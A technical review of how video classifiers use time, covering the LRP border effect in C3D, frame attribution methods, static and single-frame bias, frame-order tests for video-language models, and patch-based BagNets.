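In 2018, Anders and colleagues used LRP to measure how the evidence behind a sports classifier's predictions is spread over time. They found that the first and last frames of a clip received more relevance than the middle ones, though the cause of this "border effect", as they called it, is harder to establish.

The classifier was C3D, a convolutional network whose filters span several frames as well as an area within each frame. It learned from Sports-1M, a collection of about a million YouTube videos in 487 classes. Each input was a 16-frame clip, shrunk to 128 by 171 pixels and cropped to the central 121 by 121. The researchers computed LRP heatmaps for 1,000 test videos. For comparison, they also computed squared gradients and ran LRP on an untrained copy of the network.

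The heatmaps for individual clips looked sensible. In a tumbling clip, for example, the heatmap marked the athlete's hands as relevant, especially when they touched the trampoline, but not the trees in the background.

The usual training strategy is to cut clips from each video at random offsets, according to *Understanding Patch-Based Learning of Video Data by Explaining Predictions* (Anders, Montavon and colleagues, 2019), a book chapter that extends the study. A decisive moment is then about equally likely to fall on any of a clip's 16 frames. Averaged over many videos, the content alone should make all frames matter about equally, so if the network consistently relies more on certain frames, that needs another explanation.

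### Measuring the border effect

The researchers first added up the relevance of all pixels p in frame t, and then divided by the total for the clip:

Rₜ = Σₚ Rₚ,ₜ, Pₜ = Rₜ / Σₜ Rₜ

Pₜ is the frame's share of the relevance. If all frames mattered equally, each would have a share of 1/16, or 0.0625. The researchers averaged the shares over the test videos and fitted two curves to the averages by least squares:

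q(t) = Bt² + Ct + D, l(t) = Lt + A

B measures the border effect. It is positive if the profile is U-shaped and negative if relevance peaks in the middle. L measures the "lookahead effect" and is positive if later frames get more relevance than earlier ones.

For LRP on the trained network, the fit was q(t) = 0.0010t² − 0.0168t + 0.1085. With frames numbered from 1 to 16, this gives the first frame a share of 0.0010 − 0.0168 + 0.1085 = 0.093, the eighth frame 0.038 and the last frame 0.096. The other two fits give the following shares.

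| Network and method | B | L | Frame 1 | Frame 8 | Frame 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, LRP | 0.0010 | 0.0007 | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.096 |
| Trained, squared gradients | 0.0018 | −0.0012 | 0.136 | 0.024 | 0.112 |
| Untrained, LRP | −0.0005 | −0.0002 | 0.047 | 0.073 | 0.042 |

These shares are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. The 16 fitted shares should add up to 1, but for LRP on the trained network they add up to 0.947. If B were 0.001035, which also rounds to 0.0010, the shares would add up to 1 and the last frame's share would rise to 0.105.

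By either calculation, the outermost frames get more than twice as much relevance as the middle ones. The researchers describe the classifier as looking mainly at the bordering frames, which seems too strong. On the fitted curve, the first two and last two frames together hold about 37% of the relevance, compared with 25% if it were spread evenly, so most of it is still in the other twelve. A quadratic curve can't show whether relevance rises gradually towards the ends or jumps at the first and last frames.

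The untrained network shows the opposite pattern, which Anders and colleagues attribute to its middle frames having more connections to the output. A filter three frames wide covers an interior frame from three positions but the first frame from only two, and the difference grows over several layers. The architecture alone therefore biases the network towards the middle frames, and training reversed that bias.

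Both methods give a positive B for the trained network, which makes the effect less likely to be a quirk of LRP. But the researchers didn't test whether removing frames changed the network's predictions, so the study doesn't show how much those predictions depend on the border frames.

### Spacing the frames further apart

The border effect may arise because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the two ends of the clip, which are furthest apart, contain the most information about slow movements and changes of scene. If so, the effect should weaken when the clip covers more time. This explanation is more plausible than that of Anders and colleagues, who interpret the effect as an attempt by the network to look beyond its clip. Their interpretation can't be literally true, because the network has no access to anything outside the clip.

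The researchers tested this by changing the step size, the distance between successive frames of the clip, without retraining the network. They started with a step of 1/16, which is one frame repeated 16 times, and doubled it up to 32, where the clip spans 481 frames of the original video. B started large and fell as the step size grew, as they had predicted. They also point to a nearly static clip of a demolition derby, in which the border frames had more relevance than in their other examples.

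The result at the smallest step fits the interpretation less well. The border effect was strong there even though all 16 frames were the same picture, so the first and last frames contained no information that the others lacked. The effect must therefore depend on a frame's position in the clip, at least for such inputs. Training could have produced a fixed tendency to emphasize the first and last frames, but the experiment can't show that short training clips cause this tendency, because it used the same trained weights throughout. Testing that would require training several networks on clips of different lengths and comparing their values of B.

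With a step of 1, the correct label was among the network's top five answers for about 60% of clips. A step of 2 raised this by about one percentage point, even though the network had trained with a step of 1. Larger steps, up to 16, lowered accuracy again.

The gain required no extra resources, but it is small, and the paper gives no error bar. On a test set of 1,000 videos, it would mean ten more correct answers. The border effect also does not identify the best step size, because B kept falling after accuracy had started to drop. Trying several step sizes would have found the same setting.

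### Could padding cause it?

The untrained control shows that the architecture alone doesn't produce the border effect. The network may still have learned to use a feature of the architecture, most likely padding. C3D adds zeros before the first frame and after the last one so its filters can be centred on those frames.

Suppose a filter detects change by subtracting the previous frame from the current one, and a pixel has the value 5 in every frame of a static clip. The filter outputs 5 − 5 = 0 at every frame except the first, where the previous frame is zero padding and the output is 5 − 0 = 5. A filter that subtracts the next frame instead outputs 5 at the last frame and 0 at all the others. Both filters respond to the padding as if it were a sudden change in the video.

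This would explain the step-size experiment at least as well as the researchers' account. The border effect should be strongest when all frames are identical and weaken as the frames differ more, because the interior then also produces responses. It would also explain the untrained control, because random weights rarely cancel out exactly, so most random filters respond throughout a static clip.

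Related evidence comes from images, where zero-padding can reveal an object's position to a convolutional network. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) compared random filters with filters trained on ImageNet. The trained filters let a classifier identify the position of objects farther from the image border. Tests on an untrained network can therefore underestimate how much information about position a trained one gets from its padding.

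This doesn't prove that padding causes the border effect in C3D. Anders and colleagues didn't vary the padding. A test would be to train a version that repeats the first and last frames instead of adding zeros, so that a static clip looks static throughout. If B stayed clearly positive, that would be evidence against the padding explanation.

### The lookahead effect

The evidence for the lookahead effect is weaker because the sign of L depends on the explanation method. A frame's share rises from about 0.057 at the start of the clip to 0.067 at the end with LRP, but falls from 0.072 to 0.054 with squared gradients.

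The two results are compatible because squared gradients measure sensitivity rather than evidence. The network could get slightly more evidence from late frames and still be more sensitive to early ones. But the claim that it relies more on the end of the clip holds only for relevance as LRP defines it.

Anders and colleagues suspected that opening screens with titles and names were responsible. They moved the 16-frame window through each video from offset 0 to 256 in steps of 8 frames. L was high at offsets 0, 8 and 16, then low and roughly constant. Their example of a clip with an opening screen comes from a dog-sledding video, which the network classified as American football.

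Fades from black would fit the timing better than title screens. A title would favour the later frames only if it ended within the clip, and the three clips with a high L cover only the first 32 frames. That is about one second at 30 frames per second, which is short for a title that someone is meant to read. The researchers did not compare videos with and without opening screens.

Even if they are right about the cause, the network didn't necessarily learn to prefer late frames, because uninformative frames should receive little relevance wherever they occur. The lookahead effect probably comes mostly from how YouTube videos begin, but that can't explain the border effect.

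### Extending attribution to video

C3D treats time as a third dimension, so LRP needed no new rules. Other explanation methods need more adaptation. *Local Agnostic Video Explanations* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and Manresa-Yee, 2024) lists eleven studies from 2015 to 2023 that explain predictions on video, including the one on C3D.

Movement is a problem for methods that hide part of the input, because a mask that stays in one place covers a runner in one frame and the empty track in the next. Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, in *Visually explaining 3D-CNN predictions for video classification*, solve this by moving the mask along the optical flow, an estimate of how each point moves between frames. Each mask then follows the same object until it leaves the picture. The resulting map is useful for finding which object mattered, but much less useful for finding when it mattered.

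Coarse time resolution is another problem. Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted six explanation methods to video and tested them on three networks. RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. But their version of RISE divides a clip into only four time segments, so it would blur an effect confined to the first and last frame. Grad-CAM can be coarser still. In *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, Li, Wang and colleagues got only two distinct Grad-CAM maps for 16 frames from R(2+1)D, a convolutional video network.

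Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, computed a Shapley value for each frame instead. For frame xᵢ, they averaged over selections X′ of the other frames, kept in their original order:

φᵢ = E[f(X′ ∪ {xᵢ}) − f(X′)]

Suppose a network scores "closing a cupboard" at 0 with no frames, 0.1 when it sees only the open door, 0.2 when it sees only the closed door, and 0.9 when it sees both. The open-door frame adds 0.1 if it is added first and 0.7 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The closed-door frame's value is 0.5, and the two values add up to the full score of 0.9. Most of the evidence comes from the combination of the frames, and the Shapley value divides it between them.

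Masking part of a video with filler frames may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Price and Damen avoided filler frames by using networks that accept sequences of any length up to eight frames. For longer videos, they averaged over shorter selections of frames.

In their examples, the choice of method changed which frames were highlighted. They used Something-Something, a dataset with 174 classes that mostly depend on what a person does with an object. In a real clip of someone closing a cupboard, the Shapley values were highest for the open cupboard at the start and for the moment when the door had just closed. Grad-CAM highlighted only the first frame, as did integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a reference input and the actual input. In a clip of a spinning key, the Shapley values were highest for a frame in which the key was visibly spinning, while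 the other two methods gave the highest scores to the last frame.

Some frames had negative Shapley values, so adding them lowered the score for the correct label on average.

Some newer video networks use separate attention steps to pass information within frames and between them. *SoccerLens* (2026) extends an attribution method based on gradient-weighted attention to cover the steps between frames, because the original method covered only attention within each frame and missed how events develop.

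*Lost in Adaptation* (2026) studies video-language models, which answer questions about a video in words. It measures how much each frame contributes to the margin between the model's chosen answer and the closest alternative. Its main example is a question about a victim's death. The original model relied on one phone call and gave the wrong cause. After an intervention to restore its temporal reasoning, more of the video contributed to its answer. This is one selected example, and the scores are rescaled within each video, so they show only the relative importance of frames in that video.

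*CircuitProbe* (2025) uses attention weights to measure how many frames an attention head draws on and how far apart they are. Both measures are needed because a head that attended only to the first and last frames would have the widest possible span but an effective count of just two frames. As with attention rollout, a large weight on a frame doesn't mean that the frame supported the answer.

### The first frame in VideoMamba

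A 2026 study of VideoMamba shows how strongly a profile over time can depend on the route by which information reaches the classifier. VideoMamba is a state-space model. Instead of using attention, it processes tokens one after another and keeps a running state of fixed size. In simplified form, each step does the following:

hₛ = aₛhₛ₋₁ + bₛuₛ

Here h is the state, u is the new token's content, b controls how much of that content enters the state, and a is a decay factor that controls how much of the old state remains. VideoMamba scans the video in both directions. In the backward scan, the first frame comes last, just before the class token used to predict the label, so its contribution decays the least. The real decay factors depend on the input, but if every step kept 99.9% of the state and each frame had 196 tokens, the last frame's contribution would shrink to about 5% by the time the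 scan reached the first frame.

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested how often the first frame received the highest relevance. Their method, also called READ, calculates each token's contribution to the final state directly from this recurrence. They compared it with integrated gradients, MambaLRP (a version of LRP for this kind of network) and Layer-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM). The table gives results for the middle of three model sizes. Faithfulness is the insertion area minus the deletion area when whole frames are added or removed, so higher is better. Kinetics-400 is a video dataset covering 400 human actions.

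| Method | Kinetics-400: peak at first frame | Kinetics-400: faithfulness | Something-Something: peak at first frame | Something-Something: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 86.7% | 0.049 | 89.3% | 0.095 |
| MambaLRP | 67.0% | 0.139 | 35.7% | 0.184 |
| READ | 28.0% | 0.144 | 6.7% | 0.154 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.7% | 0.074 | 10.7% | 0.081 |

By chance, the peak would fall on the first frame in 6.2% of clips. Depending on the method, VideoMamba appears to rely on the first frame in most Kinetics clips or in relatively few.

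Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the preference to the scan order. They tested this with 40 clips of pure noise, which have no informative moments. For the Something-Something model, MambaLRP scores fell steadily from the first frame to the last, with a correlation of −0.72 between score and frame number, compared with 0.07 for READ. For the Kinetics model, the correlation was −0.51 with MambaLRP and −0.29 with READ, so some of the preference remained with READ.

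The noise test shows that position affects the scores, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. If the network really retains more of the first frame, an accurate method should reflect that. The faithfulness results are mixed. On Something-Something, MambaLRP chose the first frame far more often than READ and was still more faithful. On Kinetics the two were nearly equal. On COIN, a dataset of step-by-step tasks, READ did better, by 0.298 to 0.253. READ also divides each frame's score by a measure of how much could have reached the classifier from that position. This would remove part of a genuine preference along with any artefact.

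In COIN, which marks when each step of a task happens, READ's highest-ranked frame fell inside the marked step in only 53% of clips, compared with 47% for MambaLRP and 44% for a random choice. Blanking out all but the highest-ranked frames sometimes gave higher accuracy than using the whole clip, which fits Price and Damen's finding that some frames count against the correct label.

### Has anyone replicated the border effect?

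No study seems to have directly replicated this by measuring B in another network and then varying the step size. VideoMamba's preference is for only one end of the clip and probably has a different cause, its scan order.

The closest match comes from Li and colleagues, who used a different method. They searched for the small part of a video that keeps the label's probability as high as possible when everything else is blurred. The search tended to keep regions in the first and last frames on R(2+1)D, and in the early frames on a network that processes frames in sequence. This is encouraging for the border effect, but they report it as an impression from many examples and give no average profile.

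Their set-up also makes a lack of context from outside the clip a less convincing explanation for a preference for the ends. They divided each clip into 16 equal segments and took one frame from each, so the input covered the whole clip and not a short run of neighbouring frames. Padding, or actions whose start and finish are informative, would explain the preference at least as well.

Li and colleagues treated the preference as a fault in the explanation. They joined kitchen actions to neighbouring background footage and checked whether the highest-scoring frame fell within the action. For R(2+1)D, it did in 34% of cases. Smoothing the masks over time raised this to 46%, and their full method, which smooths over space and time together, reached 47%. But if the network did rely on the background frames at the ends, smoothing would have improved the score by hiding that reliance.

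In *Interpreting Video Features*, Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues report no border effect. They learned a mask that selects frames to "freeze", replacing each with the frame before it, to lower the label's score as much as possible. On Something-Something, the mask froze an average of 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D, a convolutional network, and 9.9 for a network that carries information forward from frame to frame. They conclude that I3D depends on shorter events. Their method was unlikely to find a border effect because the search started from the middle of the clip and penalised masks made of separate pieces, such as one covering only the two ends. It also could not freeze the first frame, which has no frame before it.

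## Do video networks use motion or single frames?

The relevance profiles that Anders and colleagues computed for C3D show which frames the network relied on, but not whether it compared them. A network that classified the sport in each frame separately and averaged the results would also have a relevance profile. Testing whether a network uses motion requires changing the motion while keeping the individual frames the same, or changing the frames while keeping the motion the same.

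Static bias is a video network's reliance on scenery, objects or single frames instead of motion. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) describes two forms. In background bias, the surroundings strongly influence the prediction. In single-frame bias, one frame is enough for the network to recognise the action. A network can have single-frame bias without background bias, for example if it recognises a dive from the diver's tucked body in one frame without using the pool.

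### Tests that remove one kind of evidence

| Test | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the frames | Order and smooth movement | Every frame |
| Reverse the frames | The direction of time | Every frame, smooth movement |
| Freeze one frame | All change | The content of that frame |
| Paint out the person | The person | The background |
| Mask the background | The background | The person and their movement |
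| Swap the background | The usual match of person and place | The person, in a different place |
| Moving dots | Colour and texture | Movement |

A network that stays accurate on shuffled frames didn't need their order for those videos. It may still have combined evidence from several frames, and it might use order in videos where order matters. A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because the network may have needed the order or may have failed because shuffling creates jerky motion that ordinary training videos don't have. Jain and colleagues found the same problem with blacked-out patches, and retraining on the altered inputs helps in both cases.

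Playing a clip in reverse keeps the movement smooth, but this test is informative only for actions with a direction. A network that uses motion should label a reversed clip of someone opening a door as "closing", whereas reversed juggling still looks like juggling.

Freezing a frame can show that one frame is enough to recognize an action, but not that the network ignores the other frames when it has them. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) combines freezing with a background swap. The researchers moved people onto unrelated backgrounds and then froze one frame of the result. If a network can still name the action, it must be using something in the foreground, such as the person's pose or an object in their hand. A background swap alone can't show this, because the network could be using the person's motion instead.

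Kobayashi and colleagues ran the background tests on TimeSformer, a video transformer, using UCF-101, a dataset of 101 actions. The network classified 91.8% of the ordinary videos correctly. It kept 69% of that accuracy with the people painted out, but only 29% with the background masked. When the researchers swapped backgrounds, it named the person's action in 19.6% of videos and the background's action in about 26% (32.7% of its errors). It named neither in more than half of the videos, which suggests that the composites also caused errors in other ways.

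The moving-dots test comes from Ilic, Pock and Wildes. *MoExDA* (Sugimoto, Ding and Tamaki, 2025) describes how the test replaces each frame with random dots that move with the people and objects in the original video. A single frame shows nothing recognisable, so only the movement reveals the action. Networks trained on ordinary video don't transfer to dots, nor do networks trained on dots transfer to ordinary video, so the test shows what a network design can learn from motion, not what an already trained network uses.

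### Scene bias and single-frame bias

Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, measured how much the scenery in a dataset gives away. They took a ResNet-50 that had learned to recognise places, kept its features fixed, and trained only a linear classifier to name the actions in UCF-101. Scene bias is then

B = log(accuracy from scene features / accuracy by chance)

The classifier reached 59.7% accuracy, against 1.0% by chance, so B = log(59.7/1.0) = 4.09. B would be zero if the scenery gave no information about the label. Because B measures the dataset, it shows that video networks could use scenery as a shortcut, but not that any particular network does.

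In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning*, Lei, Berg and Bansal (2022) trained a model to match videos with text, using one random frame from each video at every training step. At test time the model received several frames but had no component for modelling their order. On DiDeMo, a set of Flickr videos with captions, it ranked the right video first for 53.9% of descriptions. A four-frame version of the model did so for 53.1%, and a competing model trained on 64 frames per video did so for 42.8%.

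Lei and colleagues then built a harder test from Something-Something. The text queries were templates such as "Throwing [something] in the air and catching it", which don't name the object. The single-frame model scored 42.0% and the four-frame version scored 77.0%, which shows that comparing frames matters for this dataset. But only 12 of the 2,088 test videos matched each template, so a random pick would be right 0.6% of the time. The single-frame model scored far above that without modelling the order of frames, so many of these actions are recognisable from still pictures.

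### Static and dynamic information inside a network

Accuracy doesn't show what a network's internal features respond to. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, measured this with pairs of videos. They define dynamic information as anything that takes more than one frame to see, which includes a light that flashes without moving. A static pair consists of a clip and the same clip with its frames shuffled. A dynamic pair shows the same clip in two artistic styles, which changes colours and textures but not movement. For each kind of pair F, they computed S_F, the correlation between the features of the two videos across a layer's channels (its feature maps), and converted it into a share of the layer:

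share of F = exp(S_F) / [exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(S_identical)]

S_identical is the correlation between a video and itself, which is 1.

Most networks had a larger static share than dynamic share. The main exceptions were networks that sample frames densely, such as the fast branch of SlowFast, a network whose other branch samples frames sparsely.

The shares are easy to misread as counts of channels. Because S_identical is known, the correlations can be recovered from the published shares. The table lists them for the two SlowFast branches, each trained on its own, using the revised figures from the journal version, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022). Diving48 is a dataset of competitive dives.

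| Training data | Slow: after shuffling | Slow: after restyling | Fast: after shuffling | Fast: after restyling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Diving48 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Something-Something | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Shuffling the frames hardly changes the features of the slow network trained on Kinetics. When the same design is trained on Something-Something, shuffling changes its features more, and restyling the videos changes them at least as much as it did after Kinetics training. For restyling after Something-Something training, the conference version gave a figure equivalent to 0.62 instead of 0.38, which would have meant that training on this dataset also made the features robust to style. The measurements used different test videos for each dataset, so small differences between rows mean little.

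Shape also complicates the measurement, because it survives restyling and is visible in a single frame. Most of the convolutional networks with filters over time had about the same dynamic share as C2D, which has no such filters. Kowal and colleagues conclude that these networks capture little complex movement. The similarity also suggests that much of the "dynamic" share is shape.

In a second experiment, which avoids these problems, the researchers trained and tested networks on shuffled frames and compared them with networks trained normally. Shuffling reduced accuracy much more on Something-Something than on Kinetics or Diving48. The Diving48 result is surprising because the dataset was designed to require motion, with dives that differ only by details such as one extra flip. Choi and colleagues also report a low scene bias of 1.26 for Diving48, so networks can learn little about the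 dive from the pool. They can still learn a lot from the frames without their order, presumably from the diver's poses.

### When does a label require frame order?

If one frame is enough to identify the label, training does little to make a network learn motion. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the correct label's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already assigns to that label. If the scenery alone brings p to 0.99, the gradient is only 0.01, which leaves little error for motion features to correct. If the frames leave two labels equally likely, the gradient is 0.5 until the network learns a feature that separates them.

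Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, define when a label does require order. Let M(V) be the frames of video V as an unordered collection. Two labels c and c′ require order if, for every question q,

P(M(V) | q, c) = P(M(V) | q, c′)

Every collection of frames is equally likely under both labels, so a network that ignores their order can't do better than always choosing the more common label.

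Training a network on motion labels doesn't guarantee that it uses motion. Suppose every ball in a dataset rolls to the right. One that speeds up might be at positions 0, 1, 4 and 9 in four frames, and one that slows down at 0, 5, 8 and 9. A network could separate them by checking whether the ball is mostly on the left, without putting the frames in order. Adding a reversed copy of every clip removes this shortcut. Reversing the first clip gives 9, 4, 1, 0, a ball that slows down while rolling left, so the same frames now appear under both labels.

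Something-Something has classes that are close to reversals of each other, such as moving something from left to right and from right to left. But the clips are not exact reversals, so a network can still use hands and starting positions to tell the classes apart.

### Video-language models in 2026

Most video benchmarks still can't show whether a model uses frame order. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 of them in *Video-Index*. On 35, models that never saw a frame came close to the accuracy of a model with the full video. A later stage of the audit shuffled the frames, and models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy on the 51 benchmarks with results for this test. This figure includes lucky guesses, so it understates the loss somewhat. For example, a fall from 60% to 54% on four-option questions keeps 90% of the accuracy but only 83% of the margin over chance. Models kept over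 90% of their accuracy on six of 15 benchmarks presented as tests of temporal reasoning.

How well a model scores from a single frame can depend heavily on the benchmark. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) cites a model that was given a single frame and scored about 51% on EgoSchema but 9.1% on EgoTempo, both benchmarks of first-person video.

Newer tests, such as the one in *TimeBlind* (2026), use pairs of videos with the same objects and background but different events. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both videos, as *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The correct answers differ, so a model that relies on the shared scenery and gives the same answer twice would get 50% of the questions right but none of the pairs.

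*Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses computer-generated videos of scenes such as shell games, gear trains and chess moves. About 81% of the questions ask about something that happens during the clip, such as which object moved first. The best of eleven open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 55.6% correctly, while always giving the most common answer would score 28.1%. On a subset of the questions, people answered 91.2% correctly and the best model 61.1%.

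The researchers also gave five models only the last frame. These scores are rescaled so that 0 is the score for always giving the most common answer and 100 is a perfect score.

| Model | Full video | Last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.2 | 15.6 |
| Molmo2-8B | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.9 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 22.3 | 7.6 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 11.8 | 10.2 |

The models score higher when given the earlier frames, though the Gemma models sometimes refused to answer from a single image, which exaggerates their gain. Shuffling the frames is a better test of whether models use frame order. It lowered the scores of two larger models by about 10 points each and that of a smaller one by 1.5. Hanif and colleagues note that a gain near zero doesn't prove that a model makes no use of frame order, and the smaller model could have lost at most 15 points.

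These results make it hard to accept the stronger claim in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) that there is definitive evidence that vision language models treat video as an order-agnostic "bag of frames". The evidence is that shuffling the frames barely changed how well the models recognised emotions in faces. Qwen3-VL's score on one dataset went from 0.551 to 0.554. But a smile is usually recognisable in one frame, so a model that can use order might not have needed to. In the same study, shuffling caused large drops for video networks without a language model, which could mean that they use order or that shuffled clips are unfamiliar to them.

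Models do much worse on fine details of movement. Luan and colleagues tested three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on questions about speed and frequency, such as whether a toy car is accelerating. The models scored 15.7%, 32.4% and 30.5%, while guessing would give 24.4%. Models that judge the quality of generated video have a similar weakness. *IsoVRBench* (2026) finds that they fail most often on videos with shuffled or frozen frames, and that their rankings on existing benchmarks don't predict these failures.

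More training on motion doesn't necessarily help. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on 105 questions about simulated collisions, before and after training it with rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 42% with the frames in order, but from 17% to 28% with no frames, so part of the gain probably came from better guessing. Both before and after training, it did slightly better with shuffled frames than with ordered ones. Across the whole study, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of correct order included zero. The intervals are wide because there were so few questions, so the study could have missed a modest advantage. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

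Luan and colleagues had more success training on 4,000 synthetic clips, most of them built on the reversal principle. Average accuracy on four motion benchmarks rose by 4.9 to 7.6 points, depending on the model. Training on the same clips with shuffled frames changed accuracy by less than one point, which is good evidence that the models learned from frame order and not just from practice with the question format. The researchers chose the types of motion with these four benchmarks in mind, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

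These motion scores all come from open-weight models, so they probably understate what the best systems can do. On the 840 hard questions that Song and colleagues selected, Claude Opus 5 beat every open model by more than 37 percentage points with the same input, though those questions cover much more than motion.

### Self-supervised video models

Self-supervised models learn from video without labels, for instance by predicting hidden parts of it. In *The TIME Machine*, Skackauskas, Hao and Sevilla-Lara (2026) tested three such models on 14 pairs of opposite actions from Something-Something, such as moving something up and moving it down. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier on each model's fixed features. For comparison, they built TIME, a model whose only input is the paths of tracked points. They also used simulated collisions from CLEVRER, a dataset of moving geometric objects.

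| Task (accuracy, %) | VideoMAEv2 | RVM | V-JEPA 2 | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite actions | 71.9 | 81.9 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
| Is there a collision? | 77.7 | 86.6 | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| When is the first one? | 33.3 | 58.2 | 58.9 | 75.0 |
| How many are there? | 36.7 | 59.1 | 77.8 | 61.4 |

Guessing would give 50% on the opposite actions, so V-JEPA 2's features clearly contain information about direction. TIME does almost as well after training on 140 hours of simulation, compared with about 1.7 million hours of real video for V-JEPA 2. Skackauskas and colleagues suggest that current training methods rely too much on appearance, but their results support this more for some models than for others. On the full Something-Something dataset, adding TIME's features improved VideoMAEv2 by 5.7 points but V-JEPA 2 by only 0.2, so V-JEPA 2 seems to have already had most of the useful motion information.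 On Ego-Exo4D, which includes fine-grained cooking and bike repair steps, both models gained more than 10 points.

A linear classifier can show that information is present in the features, but not that a network trained for another task would use it.

### Is it wrong to use the scenery?

Someone in a swimming pool is probably swimming, in new videos as well as in the training set. Sugimoto and colleagues try to reduce static bias, but they accept that static information is useful for recognition. The pool is a shortcut, in the narrower sense, only where a pool doesn't reliably indicate swimming. Experiments with methods for reducing static bias give some idea of when that happens.

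Choi and colleagues added two penalties to training, one for features from which a second classifier could identify the place and one for confident predictions when the people were masked out. They then fine-tuned the network on other datasets. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on UCF-101, where scenery is very informative, and from 18.0% to 20.5% on Diving48, where it isn't. Across seven splits of three datasets, the relative gain had a correlation of −0.90 with scene bias. Splits of one dataset are hardly independent, so this is closer to three data points than seven, but it makes sense that the gain would be smaller where scene bias is greater.

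Kobayashi and colleagues trained one network on static evidence and penalised a second network when its features depended statistically on the first's. In one version, the first network saw only shuffled or frozen clips. On UCF-101, this reduced the share of accuracy that remained when people were removed from the clips from 69% to 61%, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. On 32 Kinetics classes that people find hard to recognise from shuffled frames, the share fell from 77% to 67%, but overall accuracy also fell from 80.9% to 73.9%. Even for these actions, which were chosen because frame order matters, the background seems to have supplied evidence that the network couldn't replace with motion.

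Milder remedies have smaller drawbacks but also smaller effects. Sugimoto and colleagues added a second stream that sees only the edges in each frame. In their best setting, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.1%, and the share of that accuracy that remained without people in the video fell from 84% to 79%. Kowal and colleagues switch off the most static channels every few training steps and report better accuracy on datasets that require motion. They also found that most networks reach their final balance of static and dynamic features in the first half of training, so a remedy probably has to start early.

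Scenery such as a pool or a pitch is useful for sorting sports videos by type, but it doesn't help distinguish opening a door from closing it, because the scenery is the same for both actions.

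## How much can a network recognise from small patches alone?

One frame is often enough to classify a video, and BagNets test whether small patches are similarly enough to classify a photograph. These image networks look at patches 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide and cannot use how the patches are arranged. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced them in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* as a modern version of an older approach. Before deep learning, the best image classifiers counted how often certain small features occurred in a picture and ignored where they were, much as one might guess a document's topic from its word counts. On ImageNet, those models ranked the correct label among their five highest-scoring answers for at most 75% of images, a measure called top-5 accuracy.

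### One score per patch

A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 filters replace most of the 3 by 3 filters. A 1 by 1 filter combines values at a single position, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. Each unit in the last convolutional layer therefore depends on only q by q pixels, where q is 9, 17 or 33.

For each patch xᵢ, the network computes a vector of 2,048 features, f(xᵢ). A linear classifier with weights w_c turns this vector into a score for each class c, and the network averages the scores over all N patches:

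ℓ_c = (1/N) Σᵢ w_c · f(xᵢ)

A softmax then converts these class scores, called logits, into probabilities. The formula doesn't depend on a patch's position, so swapping the features of two patches would leave the output unchanged. The formula also gives each patch's exact contribution to each logit, whereas other networks require an attribution method to estimate it.

With 17-pixel patches, each covering 0.6% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as that of AlexNet, an early deep network not limited to small patches. With 33-pixel patches, each covering 2.2% of the image, it was 87.6%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

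Top-5 accuracy is lenient, and the gap is wider when only the first answer counts. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies of 58.7% and 64.2% for the two BagNets and 76.1% for ResNet-50.

The number of patches that support a class seems to matter more than how strongly they support it. Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score in the 33-pixel network with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. At some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original.

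### Fingers as evidence for a fish

Brendel and Bethge searched the ImageNet validation photographs for the patches with the highest score for each class. For the tench, a fish, many of these patches showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers often pose holding their catch. Fingers are a shortcut, since they wouldn't help the network recognise a tench in a river.

Other patches showed parts of the object that also occur elsewhere. The networks recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, and so confused the jackets with printed T-shirts and websites. Typewriter keys counted as evidence for handheld computers, and a flamingo's beak could be mistaken for a stork's. In one photograph of a cleaver, the green edges of some cucumber pieces led to the label "Granny Smith". VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network, also misclassified that picture.

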